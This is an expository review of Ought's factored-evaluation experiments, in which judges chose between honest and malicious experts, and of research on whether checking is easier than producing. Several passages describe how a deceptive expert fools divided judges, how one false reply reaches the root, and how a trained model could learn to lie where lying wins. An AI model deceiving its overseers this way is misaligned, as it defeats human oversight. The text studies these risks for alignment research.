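Ought's research assistant, Elicit, later moved towards evaluation. Stuhlmüller described Elicit as a bet on dividing up the production of answers. To answer a scientific question, it might suggest subquestions, find relevant papers, answer each subquestion from a paper's abstract, and summarise the results. But at one stage about 10% of its output misrepresented the sources, which Stuhlmüller called "obviously still unacceptable". His ideas for reducing the errors included using separate models to verify the answers, and dividing up the verification by generating ways that a claim could be wrong and testing each one.

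## Whether checking is easier than producing, and easier to divide

Stuhlmüller's two ideas for reducing Elicit's errors depend on different claims. Stuhlmüller argued for separate verifier models on the grounds of "evaluation being easier than generation". Dividing up the verification requires that checking can be split into parts that someone can judge while knowing little about the rest. People often argue that checking is easier than producing and then assume that it also divides well. Factored evaluation depends more on the dividing, because a judge who can read only 650 characters can't do even an easy check if it requires reading everything.

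### Each claim without the other

Checking a Sudoku solution is both easier than producing one and easier to divide, so the two claims can look like one. A finished grid is quick to check, and 27 people could share the work by each taking one row, column or box, without needing to see the rest of the grid.

Checking a novel is easier than writing one, but the checking is hard to divide. The author may need a year to write the book, while a reader can judge in a day or two whether the ending works. But if an editor gives 300 readers one page each, none of them can tell whether the ending works.

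The reverse can also happen, where checking takes as much work as producing but is easier to divide. Suppose someone starts with 3 and keeps squaring, writing down only the last three digits each time: 3, 9, 81, 561, 721, 841. Checking the list by redoing the squarings takes exactly as much arithmetic as writing it. But the writer had to work in order, since each squaring needs the previous result, while five checkers can work at the same time, each looking at two neighbouring numbers. With a list of a million numbers, the total work is still the same, but no checker has to do more than one squaring.

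### What NP does and doesn't establish

The usual argument that checking is easier than producing comes from the theory of computation. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. A correctly completed grid is a certificate for the question "Does this Sudoku have a solution?" P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. If they do, there are questions whose certificates a computer can check quickly but which it cannot answer quickly on its own.

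Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed pair in a split second.

Having to search for an answer makes producing it harder than checking it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a checker can in principle produce an answer by proposing candidates and testing each one. But an answer made up of 60 yes-or-no choices has about 10<sup>18</sup> candidates, and a computer that tests a million a second would need more than 36,000 years to get through them.

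This argument covers less than people tend to assume. A question belongs to NP only if its certificates are quick to check, so the argument excludes everything that is hard to check. Wentworth, who had also argued that people can't factor problems well, thought it showed only that verification is easier than generation among problems where verification is easy, which he called a rather less impressive claim.

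Many things an asker wants to know have no obvious short certificate. A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but no known kind of short certificate would always prove that a large puzzle has none. Similar claims are that a program has no security hole, that no better treatment exists, or that a plan contains no hidden message. Someone who searches for a hidden message can show it to the asker if they find one, but has much less to show if they don't.

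Whether checking is easier than producing also depends on how many answers are acceptable. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that when a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can produce it can check other answers by comparing them with it. When there are many right answers, a producer can choose an easy one, while a checker may have to judge borderline cases. Checking can still be easy, though. There are infinitely many odd numbers, for example, and the last digit is enough to recognise one.

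What the producer hands over can also greatly change how hard the answer is to check. One of Wentworth's commenters suggested the task of producing a semiprime, a number that is the product of two primes. Anyone can make a very large one by multiplying two primes, but someone who receives only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it is a semiprime. If the producer also hands over the two primes, the check is as easy as in Cook's example. An asker can therefore make some work much easier to check by requiring evidence along with the answer.

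### Wentworth's counterexample and Leike's evidence

Wentworth's own counterexample concerned computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a word and stops will do. But checking is impossible in general, because no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts.

Several commenters replied that an asker doesn't need a general procedure. One compared the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.000001 inches would require precise instruments and an agreed definition of "tall", but the asker can just say "make it taller". In the same way, an asker who receives a baffling program can send it back and demand one that obviously halts or comes with a proof.

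Research on program analysis gives this reply some support. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato compared finding true statements about a program's behaviour with checking statements already supplied. They proved limits on what any procedure can do in either task, and gave a precise sense in which finding the statements is harder.

Wentworth answered that sending back doubtful work helps little against an adversary. An adversary looks for an answer that will fool both the asker and the asker's procedure, so the dangerous answer won't look doubtful. He seems right, so the sand example applies mainly to producers who are honest or careless.

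The two sides also disagreed about everyday cases. The commenter with the sand pile said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth replied that reviewing is easier only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one problem meant a death sentence. The commenter answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching bad work. Such a probability is enough when an asker can punish bad work after the fact, as in spot-checking, but not when a single missed flaw does irreparable damage.

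In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who co-proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018 and later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made the broadest case that checking is easier than producing. He noted that spectators can see who is winning a football match they could never play in, buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers can assess staff in far less time than the staff spend working. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he limited the claim to "a lot of tasks that we care about", in which he included alignment research.

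Leike's most detailed evidence came from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and agreed 94% of the time on accepting those rated highly enough for a talk. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, so the 77% figure is less impressive than it looks. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because both committees could miss the same flaw. Leike claimed only that the figures apply to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

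These reviewers also each read a whole paper. The NeurIPS figures are therefore evidence that checking takes little work, but they don't show whether forty reviewers could check a paper if each read only one paragraph.

Leike himself gave exceptions. Writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what is in them without expensive laboratory equipment, and the market is full of poor products. He also thought that code from an untrusted AI system might be an exception if nobody dares run it before reviewing it. Rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He argued, though, that if alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce, people are in trouble even without AI, because whoever solves the problem won't be able to convince anyone else.

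### Why rejecting divides better than accepting

Wentworth's critics took their best argument from software security. It is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but a correct report of one is usually easy to confirm, because the asker can read the few lines in question or watch someone break in. The same commenter had looked at some results of the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise those tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth thought this proved little, because people would mostly fail to notice the tricks that are hard to recognise.

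Another commenter noted that an asker who receives a report of a flaw can fix it and ask for the next one, but can repeat this indefinitely without ever having a reason to believe that the program does exactly what it should.

The main limit on dividing a check is that to accept an answer, judges have to find every part sound, as well as the connections between the parts. A single flaw can refute the answer, and once someone has found it, a judge often needs very little context to confirm it.

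When different judges check different steps, they can easily miss errors in how the steps fit together. Suppose one step of an argument for laser eye surgery takes a 1% complication rate from a trial that counted eyes, and the next uses that rate to calculate the expected cost to a patient. One judge confirms that the rate matches the trial, and another confirms that the arithmetic is correct, but neither notices that the rate is per eye and the patient is having surgery on both. To catch the error, someone has to see both steps, or the rate has to be labeled "per eye" so clearly that the second judge can't miss it.

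A simple chain of 20 steps has only 19 joins. But if any step might conflict with any other, there are 190 pairs to compare, and dividing the check no longer saves much reading.

Judges' errors also add up. Suppose each judge wrongly fails a sound step 2% of the time, independently of the others. Under the weakest-link rule, a sound argument of 20 steps passes only about 67% of the time (0.98<sup>20</sup>). The designers can tell judges to be more lenient, but then the judges will also pass more of the flawed steps.

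Language models succeed at far fewer mathematical proofs when only complete arguments are accepted. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent competition problems. More than half of the steps by Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, were right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely right. At university level, *QEDBENCH* (2026) found many proofs in analysis that had a sound structure and looked plausible but contained a few subtle, fatal gaps.

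Some flaws in a solution aren't in any written step. In one of the competition solutions, the model split a problem into cases and left one out. A judge who sees only one of the cases can't notice this, and even judges who see more of the solution may overlook an omission, as Ought's film-review experiments later showed. Debate researchers also encountered long arguments whose flaws nobody could trace to a particular step.

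Dividing a check can also fail to produce easier questions. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) gives the example of judging a plan to solve climate change. Judging such a plan might raise complex economic questions, and answering those might require predictions about the effects of climate change.

### What researchers have measured

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI were among the first to compare these abilities within the same language models. They tested each model as a generator that answers a question, a discriminator that rates an answer, and a critic that identifies its flaws. To put the three on one scale, they took two answers from the generator and kept the one the discriminator rated higher, or the one with the less serious criticism. If the chosen answers were better on average than a single random answer, the model was better at judging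 than at producing in a useful sense.

By this measure, both rating and criticism improved the answers, except on tasks that the models couldn't do at all. Rating helped more than criticism in summarising texts, and the difference didn't shrink with larger models. The same was true of 3-SAT, a puzzle in which true-or-false values must satisfy a list of short conditions. Criticism helped more in adding six-digit numbers and in reading comprehension.

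Dividing a check depends heavily on whether a critic can locate a flaw. A 3-SAT critic can point to one unsatisfied condition, and a judge needs only the values of its three variables to confirm it. If a model can tell that an answer is bad but not where it goes wrong, a limited judge has no specific flaw to check.

The experiment also showed that people can be unreliable checkers when they work without help. The researchers had some people write summaries with a deliberate flaw and had others look for problems. The checkers found the planted flaw 27% of the time when working alone and 45% of the time when given criticisms from a model. A person could evaluate one of these summaries in about ten minutes.

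Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generation-verification gap a formal definition. Let *J*(*f*) be the average score of answers from a generator *f*. A verifier *g* scores those answers, and the low-scoring ones are dropped or count for less. The gap is

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* after filtering by *g*) − *J*(*f*).

If 30% of a model's answers are right, and 36% of the answers that pass the filter are right, the gap is 6 percentage points. Song and colleagues also defined a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. In this example that is 6/70, or about 9%. A model that is already right 99% of the time can't gain more than one percentage point, however good the verifier is.

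*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses the same name for an almost opposite measure. It defines the gap as the share of questions for which at least one of several answers is right, minus the share for which the verifier selects a right one. A large gap is therefore a sign of a poor verifier, rather than a good one as it is for Song and colleagues.

Song and colleagues found large differences between tasks when models checked their own answers. The table shows their results for three sizes of the Qwen-2 model. "B" stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The trivia gaps come from keeping the answers the model was most confident in.

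| Model size | Sudoku answers right | Sudoku gap | Trivia answers right | Trivia gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.62% | 0.04 points | 13.87% | 0.04 points |
| 7B | 2.09% | −0.07 points | 29.09% | 0.79 points |
| 72B | 8.82% | 16.99 points | 41.45% | 0.28 points |

These were four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The largest model roughly tripled its accuracy by checking its own grids, but the smaller models gained nothing, although checking a grid only requires looking for missing or repeated digits. Ought's Sudoku argument therefore holds only for a checker who can apply the rules reliably. On trivia, even the largest model gained almost nothing, presumably because recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

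Later work complicates that explanation. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as cures for imaginary diseases. All of the models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their recall of the old ones declined faster than their recognition. The gap therefore appears when a model has seen a fact often enough to recognise it but not to recall it.

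Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the right final score for about half of a set of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people propose different scores, one of them right, the model accepts only the right one in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest. Part of this advantage comes from the format, since random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right but almost never gets a basketball score right. The difference from the trivia result may also depend on who supplies the wrong answers, since a model that filters its own answers has to reject mistakes it is prone to making.

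Training can reverse the gap, leaving a model better at answering than at checking. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to an invented fact and trained models on the new version, the models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one as well.

Pandit and colleagues had three leading models of 2025 check their own mathematical proofs. The share of steps the models judged correctly was usually higher than the share they had got right. But a checker that approves every step would judge exactly as many steps correctly as the solver got right, so only the excess over that number is evidence of checking ability. Claude Sonnet 4 approved nearly every step. The weaker checkers in the study did too, which made them useless for finding mistakes.

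Still, checking a proof seems to require a less capable model than writing one. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on proofs that people had graded. They averaged the share of sound proofs that a model accepted and the share of flawed proofs that it rejected, so guessing scores 50%. The weakest small open model scored 76.6% and the best leading model 87.7%, a much smaller difference than their ability to solve such problems would suggest.

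This study also has some evidence on dividing the check. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading made models reject many sound proofs, and reduced the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that the models missed the overall structure of a proof, which can justify a step that looks wrong on its own. But the prompt was also stricter in general, which may explain part of the drop. In Pandit and colleagues' study, strong models often became better at finding the first mistake when they had to label every step. In both studies the models could see the whole proof, so neither shows what would happen if each judge saw only one step.

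Repeating the same check doesn't reliably help. Pandit and colleagues took majority votes over up to 16 quick checks by a small model and got almost no improvement, whereas letting the model reason for longer helped a lot. Naik and colleagues combined 12 judgements from eight different prompts, each looking for different kinds of error, and accepted a proof only if at least eight judgements were favourable. This raised the small models' scores by up to 9.1%. Combining judgements probably helps more when the judges make different mistakes.

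### Proofs in Lean and research without a checker

Formal proof checking is the extreme case of a divided check. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, every inference is explicit enough for a small program called the kernel to test it against fixed rules. Each step refers to the earlier results it relies on, and the kernel compares their exact statements, so it checks the connections between steps as strictly as the steps themselves. The kernel doesn't need information about the proof's purpose, and it rejects the whole proof if any step is invalid.

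Writing proofs in this form used to take enormous effort, but AI systems can now do much of that work. In May 2026, Aaronson reported in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that a Google DeepMind team had settled nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős with a system called AlphaProof Nexus. The system wrote its proofs in full in Lean, so people can know they are valid without trusting the system or following its reasoning.

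Someone still has to check that the formal theorem means what people think it means. After OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined, outside experts released the Lean code along with their assessment. The mathematician Peter Woit complained on his blog, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, that OpenAI had claimed considerably more in its press release, including the existence of the full theory with quarks, and that the experts had provided nothing about this. Lean can't settle such a complaint because its kernel checks only the theorem. A person who understands both the theorem and the press release has to compare them.

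Outside mathematics, writing down what counts as a correct answer can be as hard as producing one. A customer who wants to verify a program formally has to state exactly what it should do, which may take as much work as writing the program. Language models struggle with a simpler version of this task. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models could judge the answers they were given, but when they had to write the list of acceptable answers to check against, which is itself a generation task, they left out valid ones.

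Research work usually has no such list, so a judge's preferences matter more. If a model preferred its own output to better work by people, a hundred copies of it could divide up a comparison and still choose the worse report. Song and colleagues found a hint of such a bias. When models scored their own answers, the most common score was 10 out of 10.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a verifier: its verdicts must track the truth, running it must take far less work than producing an answer, and a generator trained to fool it must not be able to do so systematically. According to the paper, only proof kernels, program execution and the rules of games currently meet all three.

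An imperfect judge can still be useful for choosing among answers. In a simulation in the same paper, a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality chose from 4,096 candidates and achieved about half the improvement that a perfect judge would have. But no generator in the simulation had been trained to fool the judge.

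## Factored evaluation as a contest between an honest and a malicious expert

From March 2019, judges in Ought's experiments had to choose between an honest and a malicious expert without reading the text the two were arguing about. By October 2019, according to Ought, more than 60 participants were together working over 150 hours a week.

### The rules as an algorithm

In the example that Ought gives, the root question asks what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thinks of an album. The game then goes like this:

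1. Both experts read the whole review. The honest expert writes a good answer to the question, and the malicious expert writes a wrong one that sounds plausible.
2. The judge sees the question and the two answers, but doesn't know who wrote which. The judge may read at most 650 characters, or around 110 words.
3. The judge either picks an answer, which ends the game, or asks the experts a question.
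4. Each question starts a new game at step 1, with a different person as judge. The answer that the new judge picks goes back to the judge who asked.
5. The judge who asked returns to step 3. After six questions, this judge has to pick an answer.

A branch ends only when a judge picks an answer without asking any questions. The rules limit how many questions each judge can ask but not how many levels the tree can have, so a game could in principle go on forever.

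At the bottom of the tree, a judge needs something more reliable than one expert's word against the other's. Ought therefore barred both experts from misquoting the text or lying about where in the text a quotation came from. They could still choose their quotations to mislead. In its later trial with film reviews, Ought found many false claims that a genuine quotation made look likely until someone read the rest of the review.

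Stuhlmüller hoped to build up from easy questions to hard ones. If the quotations enable the judges at the bottom to choose correctly, the judges one level up receive only true replies. If those replies are enough for them to choose correctly, the next level up also receives only true replies, and so on to the root. For this to work, the bottom judges must read the quotations correctly, and every other judge must ask questions whose true answers would settle the choice.

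### Could an aircraft carrier made of ice have worked?

In his 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller used the example of Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a frozen mixture of wood pulp and water. The experts had read a long Wikipedia article about the project that the judges hadn't. Here is one path through the game.

- The root judge has to decide whether the project could have worked, according to the article. The honest answer is that it couldn't, because of fundamental problems with the approach. The malicious answer is that it could have, if military commanders hadn't opposed it. The root judge asks for the best argument in favour of the malicious answer, and hears that the television show *MythBusters* proved it possible to build a boat out of pykrete. The root judge then asks how strong this argument is.
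  - The argument judge has to choose between "There are some claims that refute it" and "It's a strong argument". This judge asks whether the main opposing claim would refute the argument if it were true, and the reply is yes. The judge then asks whether the claim is true.
    - The quotation judge has to decide whether the presenters of the show really doubted that the idea would work at full scale. The malicious expert quotes a passage about pykrete being bulletproof. The honest expert quotes a passage in which the presenters, having built a small boat, doubt that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. This judge picks the honest answer without asking anything.

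The results then travel back up. The argument judge now knows that the opposing claim is true and that it refutes the argument. The root judge learns that the best argument for the malicious answer fails, and picks the honest one.

The root judge has learned only that one argument fails. The choice is still reasonable, because a malicious expert with a better argument should have used it. But the root judge reaches the right answer without hearing the main reasons for it. One of them is that a pykrete ship would slowly sag unless refrigeration kept it at about −16 °C.

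### How a false reply reaches the root

Suppose the quotation judge picks the passage about bulletproof pykrete instead. The argument judge then hears that the presenters had no doubts, and concludes that the argument is strong. The root judge hears that the malicious answer has a strong argument behind it and picks that answer. The argument judge and the root judge have both reasoned sensibly from what they were told, and neither has seen anything to suggest a mistake further down.

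The rule about positions gives the honest expert some protection here. In the article, the presenters' doubts come in the sentence right after the one about pykrete's strength. The honest expert can point this out, and the malicious expert can't deny it.

The malicious expert could also attack earlier, when the argument judge asks whether the opposing claim would refute the argument. The malicious expert could reply that it wouldn't, because two television presenters' doubts don't determine what naval engineers could have built. This is a fair point, so it may be harder to reject than an outright falsehood.

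The root judge can go wrong even when every reply is true. If the judge asks only whether commanders raised objections to the ship, a true reply gives little information about whether the ship would have worked. A more careful judge might ask about the *MythBusters* argument and whether a pykrete ship would keep its shape, so that the malicious expert has to win on two separate points. But each extra question uses one of the six and opens another game.

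### What Ought learned from the games

In October 2019, Ought wrote that it hadn't yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably, even for reading comprehension. Ought didn't report how often each side won, so it is hard to tell how far the games fell short. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah called the work distinct progress but thought the experiments were too exploratory to support big conclusions.

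Ought had expected participants to discover good questioning strategies over time as they learned the rules, got feedback and tried to win. They did develop some interesting norms and tactics, but many of their strategies worked only for these rules and for Pitchfork reviews. For example, a player might notice that reviewers tend to give their verdict in the last paragraph, and always ask for a quotation from there. This might win games, but it wouldn't help someone decide whether to have laser eye surgery.

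Ought's employees and the participants also found it hard to invent good strategies. Ought concluded that a few people needed to work on them in long stretches, and that a background in probability and logic helped. Shah took the difficulty as a sign that the people who supervise AI systems will need training in giving feedback.

### Four ways to question the experts

Ought described four of the strategies that people had proposed. In claim validation, proposed by Erol Can Akbaba, the judge splits each answer into separate claims. The malicious answer about Habakkuk makes two claims, that the ship was technically feasible and that the commanders' opposition stopped it. The experts give evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. If each answer makes two claims, the judge uses four of the six questions to ask for evidence and has two left to compare it. The method also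 checks only what the answers contain, so an answer that leaves out the most important fact could pass.

In Liam Donovan's strategy, malicious credences, the experts give the probability that each answer is the better one and say which parts of it are likely to mislead. They then offer the evidence that should change the judge's mind most. The malicious expert can give insincere probabilities, but these can still help the judge find where the experts disagree. If both experts give a 95% probability that the presenters built a boat, the judge can skip that claim and ask about one that the first expert puts at 95% and the second at 5%.

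Paul Christiano and William Saunders proposed that the judge should always ask the experts for a procedure for choosing between the answers, and then follow it. This works for any subject, and the judge doesn't need to know in advance what matters. But the malicious expert can propose a procedure too, such as finding out whether anyone has built a boat from pykrete. A new judge then has to choose between the two procedures, and would start by asking for a procedure for doing that, so eventually somebody has to recognise a good procedure without help.

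Saunders also proposed factored justification, and Mati Roy proposed a similar method called factored explanation. Before the questioning starts, the experts write out a complete argument for each answer in a standard format, supporting claims with smaller claims, and the judges then check the two arguments. In the ordinary game, the malicious expert can tell one judge that pykrete never sags and another that the designers had solved the sagging, because the judges don't share what they are told. When the arguments are written in advance, the malicious expert has to commit to one story, and the honest expert can point out any contradictions in it.

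Ought considered none of the four sufficient on its own, but thought all of them contained the beginnings of something better. It decided that its own staff would design strategies meant to work beyond reading comprehension and test them in stages, starting with single-layer trees. It also set up a board of ten academics to review its experiments.

### Avoidable mistakes

Malicious experts sometimes won because a participant had misread the question or the text. A single mistake can be enough, as in the Habakkuk example, and deeper trees give more chances for one. If each of five judges on a path chooses correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, and any wrong choice makes the result at the root wrong, that result is right only about 77% of the time (0.95<sup>5</sup>).

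Ought planned to reduce errors by ensembling judges' votes. If three such judges vote on each of the five choices, the majority is wrong on any given choice about 0.7% of the time, and the root is correct about 96% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the judges make unrelated mistakes. That may be realistic when a judge is tired or reads too fast, but a well-made lie will tend to fool all three. Voting should therefore help more against carelessness than against deception. It also triples the amount of judging in trees that were already too big.

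### A tree that ran for two months

One evaluation tree ran for over two months without anyone choosing an answer to the root question. By then it had 42 subquestions, and 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments. Each question took between four and five assignments on average, probably because it needs two expert answers and at least one visit from a judge, who must return whenever a reply arrives.

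Ought called this an extreme example, but the rules allow much larger trees. If every judge above the bottom level asks all six questions, a tree with four levels below the root has

1 + 6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296 = 1,555 nodes,

where each node is a question that some judge has to decide. The first two levels below the root already contain 42 questions, as many as the participants asked in two months. At the same pace, the full tree would take about six years and 7,000 assignments. If judges asked three questions instead of six, the tree would shrink to 121 nodes, but each judge would have less to go on.

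A single path from the root to the bottom of the large tree has only five nodes. If the experts can agree on the path that matters, the judges can skip almost everything else.

### Most Interesting Branch

Ought introduced Most Interesting Branch, a version of the game meant to make trees finish. The two experts agree to explore one path down the tree, as in debate, and they accept each other's answers everywhere else.

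In the tree above, each of the four judges above the bottom level could still ask six questions. The experts would contest one of the six, and one side would yield on each of the other five. The game would involve 25 questions instead of 1,555. Judges would decide only the five on the contested path, including the root, and the other 20 would need no judge.

In the Habakkuk example, the malicious expert might concede that the opposing claim would refute the *MythBusters* argument if it were true, and contest only whether it is true. If the quotations then support the claim, the malicious expert can't go back and argue that the presenters' doubts were irrelevant. The honest expert might concede that *MythBusters* provides the best argument for the other side, even if the article contains a better one, because the honest expert can defeat the *MythBusters* argument.

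In the full game, the malicious expert could spread falsehoods across hundreds of questions and wait for one careless judge. With a single path, the malicious expert has to rely on the lies along that path, and the honest expert can concentrate on them.

Under this rule, the honest expert cannot correct every falsehood. Suppose the malicious expert has given false replies about the sagging, the cost and the amount of steel. The honest expert can contest the reply about sagging, but then has to let the other two stand, and the root judge may rely on them. The rule is safe for the honest side only if winning the contested point is enough to decide the root question. The experts may also want different paths, since the malicious expert would prefer the one where a lie is hardest to expose and the honest expert the one where it is easiest. Cooperative participants can agree on a path, but two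 real opponents would need a rule for who chooses.

### Assigned honesty and human malice

Ought told its honest experts to be honest and rewarded only the malicious ones for winning. A model trained on the judges' decisions wouldn't have a fixed role. It would give whichever kind of answer won more often, which could vary by type of question.

Suppose honest answers win 90% of the games about plain statements in a text but only 40% of the games about irony, and one game in five is about irony. Honest answers then win 80% of games overall, but an expert who cared only about winning would learn to be honest about plain statements and lie about irony. Ought's honest participants would be honest about both because that was their job. To predict what a trained model would do, experimenters would need the win rate for each type of question.

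Human participants may also be much less dangerous than the worst possible opponent, even with the advantages Ought gave them. A person might think of a few false answers to a question and choose one, while a model in training could try thousands and learn from whichever fooled the most judges. Ought's participants also seem to have been good-natured about deceiving each other, since Ought thanked them for sneaking jokes into their malicious answers.

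The experiments also used an unusually convenient kind of expertise, because everything the experts knew about the subject came from a short text that they could quote. Stuhlmüller wanted to widen the gap between the experts and the judge by using experts who had read a whole book, could search Google, or knew physics when the judge didn't. He also wanted to try more subjective questions. A physicist's knowledge isn't all in one text that both sides accept, and no quotation can settle how much risk a particular person should take to get rid of their glasses. For such questions, the bottom judges would need something other than quotations to rely on.

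Stuhlmüller said in the same talk that it had taken about six months to arrive at this kind of experiment. He hoped for fairly conclusive evidence within a year or so, at least for limited sets of questions. Ought ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. In the follow-up trial, published in January 2020, it kept the quotations but replaced the open-ended questioning with arguments that experts had written in advance.

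## Factored evaluation of written arguments about film reviews

In Ought's follow-up trial, one expert wrote a short argument for a claim about a film review, a second expert attacked it with quotations, and judges who hadn't read the review each assessed a single step. Every argument was finished before the judging began, so the researchers could count how often the combined verdict was right, which Ought hadn't reported for the earlier game. One of the five researchers was William Saunders, who had proposed a similar method called factored justification.

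### How the experts built an argument

For each argument, Ought picked a Roger Ebert film review at random. An expert read the whole review and wrote a root claim about it. One such claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to assign a probability of at least 90% to a claim meant to be true, or at most 10% to one meant to be false. The expert then supported the claim, whether true or false, with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review.

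A second expert also read the review and added rebuttals, which had to be quotations too. A rebuttal could undermine the root claim or a subclaim, or show that the first expert had quoted something out of context. If the root claim was false, the first expert was malicious and the second was honest, but if it was true, the second expert had to make a good argument look bad.

Ought prepared each argument in three versions:

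- At depth 0, judges saw the root claim and nothing else.
- At depth 1, they saw the root claim with 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttal.
- At depth 2, the root claim rested on subclaims and each subclaim rested on quotations, with rebuttals at both levels.

Suppose the expert supports the claim about gender relations with three subclaims: the reviewer admires the heroine's independence, the film makes fun of her chauvinist boss, and the ending rejects a conventional marriage. This depth-2 argument has four steps. In each of the first three, judges see one subclaim and its quotations, and estimate how likely the subclaim is to be true. In the fourth, judges see the three subclaims and the root claim, and must estimate how likely the root claim is to be true, assuming the subclaims are. A judge at this step who doubts that the film makes fun of the boss must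 ignore that doubt, because other people are checking that subclaim.

Nobody in this trial saw the whole argument, so a fixed rule had to turn the separate judgements into a verdict. In debate, by contrast, the judge usually reads everything both sides have said before choosing a winner.

### From probabilities to a verdict

At least four people judged each step. A step passed if a given percentile of their judgements was above a threshold, and the root claim was accepted only if every step passed. Ought could adjust both the percentile and the threshold.

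Suppose four judges give a step 20%, 70%, 90% and 95%. The 25th percentile is three quarters of the way from the lowest judgement to the next, at 20 + 0.75 × 50 = 57.5%, so the step passes if the threshold is 50%. The 1st percentile is 21.5%, so the step fails even if the threshold is only 29%. With the 1st percentile, one sceptical judge can therefore make the whole argument fail.

The weakest-link rule rejects many sound arguments, even short ones. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, independently of the others, a sound argument of four steps passes about 66% of the time (0.9<sup>4</sup>). At 4.2 steps, the average for a depth-2 argument in the trial, about 64% pass. For 90% of sound four-step arguments to pass, judges would have to accept 97.4% of sound steps. Independence is a pessimistic assumption because one expert wrote all the steps of an argument, so the rejections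 may be concentrated in a few badly written arguments. In that case, more sound arguments would pass.

The same strictness also helps judges reject false claims, though sometimes for the wrong reason. Suppose an argument for a false claim has three sound steps, which judges each accept 90% of the time, and one flawed step, which they accept half the time. The argument passes 0.5 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> = 36% of the time. Out of 100 such arguments, judges would reject about 64, but in about 14 of those they would miss the flaw and wrongly reject a sound step. The rejection rate for false claims can therefore overstate how well judges find flaws.

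Ought measured precision, the share of accepted claims that are true; recall, the share of true claims that the rule accepts; and accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. It wanted high precision first and then as much recall as it could get, so it was willing to lose true claims to keep out false ones. This makes sense if the verdicts will be used to reward a model, because rewarding convincing falsehoods trains the model to produce more of them.

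### Results at three depths

The experts wrote arguments about 51 reviews, and 49 of these had at least four judgements on every step. Of the 49 root claims, 24 were true and 25 were false. The judges made 2,722 judgements, including 1,552 on the 207 steps of the depth-2 arguments.

At depth 0, where the judges saw no argument, their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims. When they had to choose between "true" and "false", they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly, which is worse than the average for coin tosses but well within the range of chance. They were evidently guessing, and couldn't pick out the true claims by how plausible they sounded.

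For each depth, Ought then searched for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 72nd | 30th | 1st |
| Threshold | 59% | 69% | 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |
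| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 arguments, although Ought said it had restricted the analysis to 49, so the three columns don't cover exactly the same arguments.

At depth 2, the rule accepted 11 claims, ten of which were true, but it rejected more than half of the true claims. It gave the right verdict on 34 of 49 claims (69%), while always answering "false" would have been right 51% of the time. Because there were so few arguments, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is wide, from about 55% to 80%. The interval for precision, the share of accepted claims that were true, is even wider, from about 62% to 98%, because it is based on only 11 claims.

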